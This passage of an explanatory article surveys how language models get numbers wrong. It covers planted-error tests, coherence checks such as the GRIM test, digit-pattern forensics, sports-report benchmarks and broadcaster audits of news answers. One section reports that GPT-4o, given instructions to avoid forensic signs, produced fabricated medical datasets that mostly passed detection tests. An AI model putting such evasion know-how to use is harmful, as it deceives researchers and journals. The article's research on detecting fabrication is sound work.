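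The newspaper figures have their own bias, because a correction appears only if somebody notices the error. Readers probably notice 2 tons in place of 20,000 more often than 30 million yen in place of 35 million. Errors of scale may therefore make up a smaller share of all printed errors than of corrected ones.

### Which number errors are hardest to detect?

The Nikkei researchers also tested whether language models could find errors without looking anything up. They planted errors in articles from December 2020, using a different method for each type:

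- For a value, they substituted a random number with the same number of digits.
- For a date, they changed the day, the month or the year, moving the year by at most five.
- For scale, they made a round number larger or smaller, or swapped one Japanese numeral unit for another, such as "trillion" for "hundred million".
- For a unit or period, they used software that finds related words, which in one case turned kilometers into miles.

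If a figure appeared more than once in an article, they changed every occurrence so that a model could not find the error by spotting an inconsistency. The full test had 1,200 cases: 100 for each type of number error, 700 with a wrong name or other word, and 100 with no planted error.

The models had to mark the exact words that were wrong. After seeing six worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 52.0%. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were real errors (precision), but it found only 38.8% of the errors in the articles (recall). Two open models with about 8 billion parameters had F1 scores of 10.9% and 14.7%. Training them on thousands of articles with planted errors raised their scores to 36.2% and 30.8%.

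Those scores cover names and other words as well as numbers. Iwamoto and colleagues give exact scores by error type for a parallel test on Japanese articles from the public site Wikinews. On that test, GPT-5.4's F1 was 70.2% for scale, 57.1% for units and periods, 37.3% for values and 34.0% for dates. The better of the two trained models also scored lowest on dates among the number errors, at 16.0%.

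The researchers suggest that errors of scale and unit are easier to detect because they often put a figure far from the true value. If an article gave the highest human body weight on record as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms, a reader would see the mistake without knowing the record. But a date that is wrong by a year, or a percentage that is slightly off, is usually still believable. The researchers judged one planted change, from 24% to 31%, to be hard to detect even with knowledge of the world.

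If HaluEval is a fair guide, most of the number errors that models make are hard to detect. They may be even harder to find than the planted ones. A random three-digit substitute for Mahomes's 182 yards could be 940, which is far too high for any quarterback, whereas the model wrote a plausible 286. GPT-5.4 also did much worse on 147 errors that Nikkei had printed and corrected, with an F1 of 16.9%. Those errors may have been harder partly because they had already got past the newspaper's editors.

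### Are exact figures more reliable?

A reader might take "286 yards" more seriously than "almost 300 yards", because an exact figure suggests that somebody looked it up. This is partly justified when the figures come from people. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how people and models express doubt, speakers often use a round number when they don't know the exact value, and listeners usually understand it as approximate. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that the extra digits carried information that people's confidence ratings did not.

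Experiments have also found that exact figures are persuasive. In one study, described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants thought people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" were more confident than those who said "2,600 miles". In a second part, 163 people guessed the prices of various items after seeing suggestions from an audience, then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested ones like $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that this finding is about perceived confidence, not real expertise.

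Precise figures can influence people more than round ones, but it is less clear how far this applies to figures from a machine. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that a figure like $29.75 influenced people's later estimates more than $30 did, but only when it came from a person. Precision made no difference when they presented the same kind of figure as the result of an automated procedure. A chatbot is automated, but it answers in conversational sentences, so readers may well treat its figures more like a person's.

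A language model needs no more knowledge to write an exact number than a round one. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that 15 open models would give each whole number when asked for a random one, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, the models gave multiples of ten about as much probability as they would have if every number were equally likely. After tuning, they gave them between 0% and 12% of that amount. One tuned model, asked for a number from 1 to 30, chose 17 with a probability of almost exactly 1 when its reply began with "Answer:".

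That experiment shows that a model can produce a very specific number, with near certainty, when no fact supports it. It doesn't show that models avoid round numbers when they invent a price or a population. A round number may seem a poor answer to a request for a random one, but it is a natural way to state a price.

None of these experiments compared how often round and exact figures in model-written text are wrong. One reason to expect more errors among exact figures is that they leave less room for error. Someone who knows a town's population only to within 10% will often be close enough if they say "about 50,000", but will almost certainly be wrong if they say "48,312". However, a model that has memorized the population will also write an exact number, so a reader can't tell from the digits alone whether the figure was remembered or invented.

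Even specialists may not notice fabricated figures. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, ten scientists and engineers read a model's answers to questions about their own papers. Only one mentioned invented numerical data without prompting, and none of the others reported it when given a checklist. The study does not give the number of answers that contained invented data, so a detection rate cannot be calculated. Eight of the ten did notice wrong details, which could include numbers.

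### Figures that contradict each other

Sometimes other figures in the same text expose an error. If 45% of the people in a survey answered yes, 38% answered no and 22% were undecided, the total is 105%, which is too far from 100% for rounding to explain. A woman born in June 1950 who died in March 2010 was 59, so an obituary that gives her age as 60 has the age or a date wrong. In a class of 25, each pupil is 4% of the total, so the share who are left-handed cannot be 35%. These coherence tests need no outside source, and software can carry out many of them.

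A consistency check would catch one of the errors planted in the Nikkei study. The researchers changed the date of Apple's first iPhone announcement from 2007 to 2004 but left a phrase saying that ten years had passed since then. A reader who knew when the article appeared could tell that the date and the phrase did not match.

A failed coherence test shows that at least one figure is wrong, but it may not show which. The obituary could have the wrong age, birth date or date of death.

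Passing the test is also weak evidence that the figures are right, because a model can produce a coherent but false set by taking its numbers from the wrong event. Mahomes could have completed 26 of 38 passes for 286 yards, an average of 11 yards per completion. If most of those figures do come from his 2020 Super Bowl, that would explain why they fit together.

Models can also invent large amounts of coherent data. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* describes how GPT-4o produced records for 6,166 fictional surgical patients. Every patient's body mass index matched the stated height and weight, and all the proportions added up to 100%. The researchers considered the averages and ranges plausible.

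The averages are a clue that the data were fabricated. Heights ranged from 150 to 199 centimeters with a mean of 174.51, and ages from 18 to 89 with a mean of 53.52. Both means are almost exactly halfway between the lowest and highest values, which checking each record separately would not reveal. A program that picks every value in a range equally often would give this result, but the heights of real patients cluster around the middle, and their ages depend on who needs surgery.

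### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a coherence test for averages called Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means (GRIM). It uses the fact that a group of whole numbers can have only certain averages.

Suppose a model summarizing a survey reports that 20 customers rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that the mean rating was 3.47. The ratings would have to total 69.4, but whole numbers always add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45, and 70 gives 3.50. Either the mean or the number of customers is therefore wrong, or the ratings were not whole numbers.

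For a mean M of N whole numbers, reported to two decimal places, the steps are:

1. Multiply M by N and round to the nearest whole number, T.
2. Divide T by N and round to two decimal places.
3. Compare the result with M. If they differ, the mean is impossible.

The test catches more errors in smaller groups. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a randomly wrong mean has an 80% chance of failing. With 75 answers, that chance falls to 25%, but if a report contains six randomly wrong means, the probability that all six pass is only 0.75⁶, or 17.8%. With 100 or more answers, practically every two-decimal mean passes.

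Percentages with one decimal place are easier to test, because the method works for groups of up to about 1,000. Brown and Heathers set the reader an exercise: show that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible. It is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

"The GRIM Test" checked psychology articles published between 2011 and 2015, before large language models existed, for means that whole-number data could not produce at the stated sample size. Of 260 articles, 71 contained suitable data, and 36 of those had at least one impossible mean. Requests for the data behind 21 articles yielded nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

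A failed test does not prove that somebody invented the number. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists several innocent explanations. Ages may include fractions of a year, and some participants may have skipped the question, which lowers N. A score may also be an average of several answers. If each of the 20 customers had answered three questions, the mean would come from 60 whole numbers, and a total of 208 would give 3.47 when rounded.

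This last point mattered in a dispute over research on whether men respond to the smell of sexually aroused women. A critic used GRIM-style checks and found several means that seemed impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible.

GRIM can detect a miscopied mean as easily as an invented one, but it requires the mean and the size of the group. It doesn't help with most figures in ordinary text, such as the price of a phone or the population of a city, because any whole number is arithmetically possible.

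### Digit patterns in large datasets

Forensic statisticians can also look for unnatural patterns across hundreds of numbers. In a well-known example from 2023, Italian eye specialists asked GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial comparing two types of corneal transplant. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the data covered 160 men and 140 women and favored one operation. A real 2010 trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery. GPT-4's numbers were not hallucinations in the usual sense, because the researchers had asked for them. GPT-4 was also using a data-analysis tool that can run code, so a program may have generated many of them.

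Two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, examined the dataset at the request of the journal *Nature*. Too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8, and some patients had names that did not match their recorded sex. They also found no correlation between eye measurements before and after surgery.

A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, lists further problems. No values were missing, which is very unusual in a real trial. Many patients were exactly 17 years old, and some had surgery planned for a weekend. The second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed. Unlike the biostatisticians, the post's author would not expect a high correlation between vision before and after the operation.

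A test of last digits compares how often each digit occurs with how often it should. Suppose a dataset contains 400 ages. If the patients vary widely in age, each last digit should occur about 40 times. Now suppose that 60 ages end in 7, 60 end in 8 and 35 end in each of the other digits. The usual measure of the mismatch is the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If all last digits were equally likely, each would be expected to appear 40 times in a dataset of 400 ages. When the counts for two digits differ from 40 by 20 and the counts for the other eight differ by 5, the chi-squared statistic is 2 × 20²/40 + 8 × 5²/40 = 25. A value this high would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. With the same proportions in a dataset of 80 ages, the statistic is only 5, which could easily occur by chance.

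Real data can fail this test as well. If a nurse rounds blood pressure readings to the nearest ten, too many of them will end in zero.

Digit tests can be very effective when there is enough data. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, researchers took genetic measurements from 100 tumor samples and added 50 fake samples made with three methods, including random number generation. A classifier that used digit frequencies separated the real samples from the fake almost perfectly. But the fakes did not come from a language model, and the result may not hold for fabrication methods that were missing from the classifier's training data.

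Someone who knows the tests can also try to avoid them. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, had GPT-4o fabricate 12 datasets and found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 tests. Seven of these signs were repetitive patterns in last digits, and others were miscalculated ages and first visits that fell on weekends. They then customized the model with detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. The 12 datasets it produced failed only 14 of 304 tests, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

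Digit tests are of little use for a typical chatbot answer, which may contain five or ten figures about different things. Such figures have no expected distribution to compare them with, and there are too few of them to show a pattern. A suspicious digit in one figure is also very weak evidence. Suppose that one age in ten is fabricated, and that 30% of fabricated ages end in 7 or 8, compared with 20% of real ones. An age of 47 would then have about a 14% probability of being fabricated, up from 10%.

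## What do number errors look like in sports reports?

Computer-written match reports often contain miscopied statistics and miscalculated figures, such as half-time scores. Researchers can study these errors closely because professional games have box scores, which are public tables of statistics. A basketball box score lists each player's points, rebounds (catches of the ball after a missed shot), assists (passes that lead directly to a basket) and shots. It contains most of the figures a report is likely to mention, so a checker usually knows where to look.

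### A worked example

Suppose the Gulls beat the Foxes 98–91, and the box score includes these four players:

| Player | Team | Points | Rebounds | Assists | Shots made | Shots attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole | Gulls | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Reyes | Gulls | 17 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Banks | Foxes | 28 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| Marsh | Foxes | 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

A model then writes this report:

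> The Gulls beat the Foxes 98–91. Cole made 55% of his shots and had 26 points and 11 rebounds, his third double-double in a row. Reyes added 17 points and 10 rebounds.

A double-double is a game in which a player reaches ten in exactly two of five statistics: points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. Four of the report's eight figures are wrong.

| In the report | Correct | What went wrong |
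|---|---|---|
| Cole's 26 points | 24 | Wrong value |
| Reyes's 10 rebounds | 5 | Marsh's value, given to Reyes |
| Cole's 55% shooting | 45% (9 of 20) | Wrong calculation |
| Cole's third double-double in a row | First | Wrong streak |

Marsh's 10 rebounds would get past a checker that only looked for each number somewhere in the table. The shooting percentage is not in the table, but a checker can calculate it. Checking the streak requires box scores from other games. Cole had a double-double in this game, but if he had 19 points, 8 rebounds and 3 assists in the previous one, the streak is only one game long.

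### RotoWire and its extraction metric

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a dataset used in much of the research on sports reports. It pairs about 4,900 basketball reports with tables of statistics from the games. Professional writers wrote the reports for fans of fantasy basketball, a game scored with real players' statistics. The reports average 337 words, and each game has 628 table entries.

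The researchers wanted reports that mainly convey what is in the tables. They also collected 10,900 fan-written reports, but these often strayed from the statistics, and every model they trained on them did poorly.

To check a model's reports automatically, they relied on the idea that it is easier to extract facts from a report than to write one. Their metric has three steps:

1. In each sentence, pair every player, team or city with every number.
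2. Use a classifier to predict which statistic each pair expresses, if any. This gives triples such as (Cole, 26, points).
3. Look up each triple in the table.

The score, called relation generation precision, is the share of distinct extracted triples that the table contains:

precision = |E ∩ S| / |E|

E is the set of triples extracted from the report, and S is the set of triples in the table. Despite its name, this score measures the accuracy of the report, not the precision of a checker.

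From the report on the Gulls, a perfect classifier would extract six triples: two team scores, and points and rebounds for Cole and Reyes. Four of them match the table, so the score is 4/6, or 67%. The metric excludes the percentage and the streak because this table has no column for them. It therefore misses two of the four errors and gives a score above the report's true accuracy of 50%.

On RotoWire's development data, human-written reports scored 92%, a simple program that inserted statistics into fixed sentences scored 99%, and the neural models scored between 47% and 71%. In one sample, a neural model gave both teams the same record of 38 wins and 26 losses, and wrote that the Rockets "were able to out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49". The classifier makes mistakes, so the human writers' 92% does not mean that 8% of their statistics were wrong.

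The metric's main weakness is that a wrong number cannot lower the score unless the classifier extracts it. In tests, the classifier recovered only about 60% of the facts that the tables supported. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, compared the metric with careful human checking. The metric found only 34% of the wrong numbers, and only 57% of the numbers it flagged were wrong. Systems had still scored above 90% on it.

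Some of the missed errors were similar to Cole's streak. One report had the Raptors outscoring the Heat 64–52 in the first half, but the tables give points by quarter, not by half. Another credited a player with 37 points over his last two games, when the total was 33. Neither the metric nor the system that wrote the report had data on the earlier game.

*Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reported a bug in the code that computed the metric, so scores from before the correction are not directly comparable with later ones.

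### Marking errors by hand

Human checking can be unreliable too. Wiseman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to count the facts in a sentence that the box score supported and those it contradicted. In human-written reports, the workers counted an average of 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence, about a quarter of all the facts they counted. Professional writers are unlikely to get that many statistics wrong, so the crowdworkers probably made many mistakes.

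Thomson and Reiter, at the University of Aberdeen, designed a more careful method. Annotators mark each specific error in a report, correct it and assign it to one of six categories:

- Number: a wrong number, in digits or words.
- Name: a wrong person, team, place or day of the week.
- Word: another wrong word, such as "outscored" for a team that scored less.
- Context: a true statement that misleads, such as mentioning an opponent as if he played for the team just named.
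- Not checkable: a claim that would take too long to check or for which there is no information.
- Other: any other mistake.

The researchers recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. To qualify, a worker had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a sample report. Of the 18 people who attempted this, ten made no real effort and four others failed. Three of the four who passed marked every report, at about $20 an hour, and the researchers combined their marks by majority vote. Each report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

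The method measures factuality rather than faithfulness, so a correct guess about a team's next opponent does not count as an error, even if the system had no fixture list.

When a sentence can be corrected in several ways, annotators choose the correction with the fewest changes, and this affects how many number errors they count. Reyes's "17 points and 10 rebounds" needs only one change, from 10 to 5, so they mark the 10 as a number error. Changing the name to Marsh would fix the rebounds but would also require changing 17 to 12. If the report had given Reyes 12 points and 10 rebounds, changing the name would correct both figures. The annotators would then record one name error and no number errors, even though a reader would have two wrong statistics for Reyes.

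The researchers applied the method to 21 reports, averaging 289 words, from three neural systems. They found 418 errors, or about 20 per report. Of these, 184 (44%) were number errors, 105 were name errors and 80 were word errors. They estimate that a publishable sports story would have to average fewer than one error, and preferably about 0.1.

The annotators agreed well on the type of error, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors. In another 42 cases, one of the three had not marked an error, usually because he had overlooked it. Even a qualified annotator working alone would therefore miss some wrong numbers.

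### The 2021 contest to find errors automatically

Marking reports by hand is slow, so the Aberdeen researchers organized a shared task, a contest in which teams work on the same problem with the same data. Teams received 60 marked reports for training and then had to find the errors in 30 others. Thomson and Reiter (2021) report the results in *Generation Challenges*.

The training reports contained 474 number errors, nearly eight per report. Of these, 270 were in digits, 130 were in numbers spelled out as words, 34 were in "a" or "an" used to mean one, and 26 were in ordinals such as "third", often in claims about consecutive games. A checker that read only digits would miss the last three kinds. The systems also misused "double-double" 23 times, and these were counted as word errors although the term depends entirely on numbers.

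Many reports ended with a sentence about the next game, though the systems had no data about it. The systems usually guessed the opponent and the day, and the training reports contained 128 wrong days of the week. These are in effect fabricated dates, but the method classifies them as name errors.

Four teams took part. The team from Laval University entered twice, once with a program alone and once with a person who checked the program's suggestions.

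| Entry | Precision, all errors | Recall, all errors | Precision, numbers | Recall, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, program and person | 88% | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 76% | 69% | 75% | 78% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 49% | 52% | 42% | 70% |
| Laval, program only | 33% | 50% | 35% | 44% |
| Eurecom | 31% | 8% | 33% | 21% |

The best fully automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used rules to write simple true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in a report, it selected the most similar true sentences, and a trained language model compared the report's sentence with them and marked the errors. It found more than three-quarters of the wrong numbers, while the extraction metric in the 2020 study found about a third on different reports.

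The test reports contained 622 errors, and no automatic entry caught 84 of them. Plain numbers made up 33% of all the errors but only 8% of those 84. The missed errors often involved comparisons or information about several players. One report had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" in the first quarter. Both numbers are correct, but the quarter was a tie. Another error was calling Ben McLemore the "only other" Net to score at least ten points. To check that, a program needs every teammate's total and a list of the players the report has already mentioned.

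### Language models and ice hockey

The systems in those studies were trained on basketball reports, but modern language models can write a match report from a table without such training. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and GPT-3.5 on recent data from 100 ice hockey games, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Human annotators found at least one error in 76% to 89% of the hockey reports, depending on the model.

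In one of these games, HC Norilsk won 5–1 away at Kristall Saratov. Llama 2 wrote that Saratov had won "with a final score of 1-5", which gives the correct score but the wrong winner. Mistral gave two incompatible results, a 1–0 win for Saratov and a 3–1 win for Norilsk. Zephyr described a "5-0 victory" and two sentences later gave the correct score. GPT-3.5 got the result right, but annotators marked the starting time it gave as wrong.

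Newer models contradict the hockey data much less often. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) repeated the task in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* and had two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mark the errors. The table gives the share of reports with at least one error of any kind and the share with at least one statement that contradicts the data.

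| Model | Any error (GPT-5.1) | Contradiction (GPT-5.1) | Any error (Gemini) | Contradiction (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 73% | 44% | 91% | 53% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 47% | 5% | 33% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 24% | 12% | 40% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 1% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, with extra training | 2% | 1% | 11% | 3% |

In 2024, human annotators found contradictions in 54% to 74% of the hockey reports. The comparison is rough because the judge changed, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. Most of the remaining errors by GPT-4.1 and the untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 were statements that the data could neither confirm nor refute.

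The extra training in the last row used about 40,000 examples of facts paired with human-written text, none of them about these hockey games. It made the hockey reports about half as long, so there was less text that could contain errors. The two judges disagree considerably on the exact rates. Neither hockey study counts wrong numbers separately from other false statements.

### Basketball reports from play-by-play data

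In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) counted number errors separately, and their task was harder. They gave two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, a log of every play in a basketball game, which ran to more than 450 entries. To give a player's total, a model had to add up his baskets.

Each model summarized 30 games from three versions of the log: the original text, a table with a row for each play, and JSON, a format that labels every item of data. One of the researchers marked 3,312 errors in the 180 summaries. A second annotator independently marked nine of the summaries, and the two agreed on 108 of 112 number errors.

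| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Number errors per 100 words | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| All errors per 100 words | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| All errors, original text | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| All errors, table | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| All errors, JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

The last three rows are also per 100 words. JSON cut the error rate by about two-thirds compared with the original text, although it made the input more than five times as long. It probably helped partly because the original log abbreviates names, as in "L. James", and puts the player, action and distance in a single phrase. Even with JSON, a 450-word summary would contain about ten errors.

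Llama may have had a higher rate of number errors only because it used more figures. It used around 8 to 12 to describe a quarter of a game, while Qwen used 5 or 6. Over four quarters, that suggests roughly a fifth of each model's figures were wrong. For comparison, the 21 reports in the 2020 study had about three number errors per 100 words, though those systems worked from box scores.

Many of the wrong numbers in the published examples are totals or running scores. In a report on a game between the Lakers and the Hawks, Llama gave two Lakers a combined 63 points instead of 77, although its instructions prohibited calculating players' points. It also wrote that the Lakers "tie the game at 130-129", when the score was 123–123. For another game, it reported a 10–0 run, a stretch in which only one team scores, but the actual score over that period was 6–7.

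Other errors credited the wrong player. Both models sometimes replaced a lesser-known player with a star, and in one case they attributed Dalton Knecht's baskets to LeBron James. Qwen also credited James with a double-double when he had a triple-double (ten or more in each of three statistics). This counted as a word error, as it did in the 2021 contest.

Marking one summary by hand took 30 to 60 minutes, so larger studies rely on software. *SUMMIR* (2026), for example, used automated measures of factual consistency on 281,163 short insights that four models wrote about sports articles.

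### Published coverage

These error rates come from experiments. Errors in published AI-generated coverage are harder to measure because journalists and fans tend to point out the most ridiculous examples, which cannot show how often errors occur.

Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026) describes Beatline Sports, a network that publishes more than 300 AI-generated podcast episodes a day. One episode questioned whether the New York Mets' outfield defense was good enough to justify acquiring Tarik Skubal, a star pitcher. Defector found the lack of substance more striking than the factual mistakes. Vague commentary gives a model fewer chances to get a number wrong, so a report with few number errors can still be poor.

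Correct numbers can also support a wrong conclusion. In *The Monday Morning Agent*, Ismay and Smith (2026) had one AI agent analyze a common claim about football and a second agent check its evidence, numbers and wording. The second agent caught errors that changed the meaning of a result even though the counts were correct.

Sports leagues now publish AI commentary themselves. According to Sports AI Radar's *Leagues and events are turning their apps into an AI second commentator* (2026), the Premier League, the NBA and Major League Baseball are among the leagues with AI features in their official apps, and the leagues' main advantage is access to official live and historical data. This access should reduce guessing, but models can still make errors in copying or calculation. The models that Sundararajan and colleagues tested had a record of every play and still got many totals wrong.

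## What do number errors look like in news, prices and public statistics?

News has no single record of correct figures like the box score in sports. Death tolls, tax allowances and market shares come from many publishers, and the correct figure can change from week to week. Researchers have mostly relied on people to find wrong figures in what models write about the news, using crowdworkers in an early study and journalists in later ones.

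### Headlines as prompts

For the 2023 paper that introduced the term "numeric nuisance", Rawte and colleagues collected number errors in text about the news. Their dataset, HILT (HallucInation eLiciTation), contains text generated by 15 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. Half of the prompts were New York Times tweets, which the researchers treated as true, and half were headlines from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which they treated as false. Each model generated 2,500 passages for each kind of prompt, for a total of 75,000, and Mechanical Turk workers marked the hallucinations sentence by sentence.

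A prompt of this kind gives a model almost no information. The example about layoffs at Twitter began with "Twitter is said to have laid off more workers." News stories about layoffs usually give the number of jobs lost, so the model supplied the figure 600.

When a prompt describes an event that never happened, a model can invent numbers for it that have no correct value. Given the false claim that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married, one model described a ceremony with 50 guests and said that the couple had met in 2007 and that Musk had proposed in August 2019.

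The researchers divided the errors into "intrinsic" ones, which they considered relatively minor, and "extrinsic" ones. When the prompt is true, an intrinsic error adds something dubious to a correct answer, while an extrinsic error departs from the facts. When the prompt is false, the two types differ in how detailed and persuasive the resulting story is.

| | True prompts | False prompts |
|---|---|---|
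| Intrinsic number errors | 2,025 | 3,210 |
| Extrinsic number errors | 5,250 | 5,760 |
| All number errors | 7,275 | 8,970 |
| Hallucinations of all types | 71,050 | 42,002 |
| Number errors as a share of all types | 10% | 21% |

Number errors therefore made up about twice as large a share of the hallucinations when the prompt was false. A likely reason is that a model that invents an event also has to invent its details, many of which are numbers.

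The 42,002 in the table is the sum of the paper's individual counts, not its printed total. For intrinsic errors on false prompts, the paper prints a total of 33,168, but the six counts in that column add up to 16,584. The printed total is exactly double the sum, which suggests that the total is wrong rather than the counts, though arithmetic alone can't confirm this. If the total is wrong, the dataset has 113,052 annotated sentences, not the 129,000 the paper reports.

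With the corrected total, number errors make up 14% of the hallucinations, fewer than invented quotations, invented people or wrong places. The paper does not count sentences with correct figures, so this share does not show how often models get numbers wrong. All 15 models have also long been superseded, so HILT is now more useful as a collection of examples than as a measure of how current models behave.

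### What journalists found in AI assistants' answers

Later studies tested AI assistants, chatbots that can search the web before they answer. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

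The BBC says it reviewed 362 answers, but the results, published in February 2025, include accuracy ratings for 323. Of those, 100 (31%) had inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader. In the answers that cited BBC articles, the journalists found 45 wrong dates, numbers or factual statements, or about one for every five answers. The BBC did not count wrong numbers separately. It also chose questions that people ask to understand a topic, not to look up a figure, so the test was not especially likely to produce number errors.

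In one published example, an answer gave the Chrome browser's market share as 61% instead of 64.6%. Another understated the number of prisoners released early from UK jails by a factor of three, and a third gave the year of the singer Liam Payne's death as 2023 instead of 2024. Few readers would notice these errors without checking.

Perplexity gave the wrong dates for the disappearance of Michael Mosley, a British broadcaster who died on the Greek island of Symi in June 2024. It said he went missing on Wednesday, October 30, and that his body was found on Sunday, November 3. He actually went missing on Wednesday, June 5, and was found on Sunday, June 9, so the weekdays fit both the real dates and the false ones. The source article may have given only the weekdays, as news stories often do, and the model may then have added dates that matched them.

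Other details in the answer conflict with an October disappearance, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem without opening another page. Perplexity described a search in "scorching temperatures" and gave a time in British Summer Time, which had ended on October 27. It also mentioned a series that would air posthumously in October 2024, although by its own dates Mosley was alive for almost the whole month.

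### A larger study in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger version of the test with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the same four assistants. The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, using the same 30 questions in 14 languages.

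The journalists found a significant fault in 45% of the answers, most commonly poor sourcing. Significant accuracy faults, including misquotations, affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants. The rate of accuracy faults varied much more between broadcasters, from 8% to 40%, though some of that variation may be due to how strictly the journalists judged.

Among the BBC's answers, the share with significant accuracy faults fell from 31% in the first study to 25% in the second. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the questions changed and the second study used free versions of the assistants, whereas the first used paid versions of at least three. The companies have also released newer models since then. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July 2026.

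Journalists found significant faults other than sourcing problems in 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" but in only 9% of answers to "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?", the lowest rate for any question. Each percentage is based on about 90 answers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of World Cup hosts, three, had been settled for years. The death toll kept rising after the earthquake in March 2025, and articles with earlier tolls stayed online.

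Some answers about the earthquake confused a forecast with a count. Soon after it struck, the US Geological Survey estimated how many people might have died. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the agency had initially estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000". RTVE's journalist thought it more accurate to say that the agency's model gave a 35% probability of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. Perplexity gave the Italian broadcaster Rai the range of 10,000 to 100,000 and said the figures were not officially confirmed, which makes a forecast sound like a provisional count.

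Assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 times, across the 30 shared questions and others that individual broadcasters added. For a disputed or changing figure, "nobody knows yet" can be the most accurate answer. One BBC journalist criticized Gemini for giving an explanation instead of saying that the answer was unknown.

### Right number, wrong context

The study and its companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), include several other wrong or misleading figures.

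| Assistant | What it wrote | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | NATO has 30 members | It had 32, but Copilot relied on an article from 2023 |
| Copilot | Two astronauts should return in February 2025 | They had already returned when Copilot answered in June |
| ChatGPT | The UK and Europe have had only seven cases of bird flu | The UK alone had seven |
| Perplexity | Vladimir Putin has been president for 25 years | He was prime minister for four of those years |
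| ChatGPT | Climate change intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events | Researchers had enough data to study only 29 of the 219 |

All five figures had a real basis. Two were out of date, and the other three applied to something else, either a larger region, a different office or a larger group of events. Perplexity's error may have come from a source that said Putin had ruled Russia for 25 years, which would fairly describe his time in power but not his time as president.

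ChatGPT's sentence about the weather is the hardest to catch, because both of its numbers match the source. A reader would conclude that climate change intensified about 11% of the events (25 of 219). Among the events that researchers could study in detail, the share was 86% (25 of 29). Nobody knows the share for the other 190. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern across three audits, in which chatbots could get facts right and still fail on context and judgment.

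A quotation can also have the right number but the wrong words around it. Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" for refuse workers in Birmingham, but the BBC had reported her words as "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

In other answers, the journalists could not tell whether the numbers were right. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF many figures on China's exports. Many of them were in neither of the sources it cited, though some may still be true. According to the EBU, checking a single answer could take journalists several hours, so an ordinary reader is unlikely to do it.

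### Allowances, limits and rates

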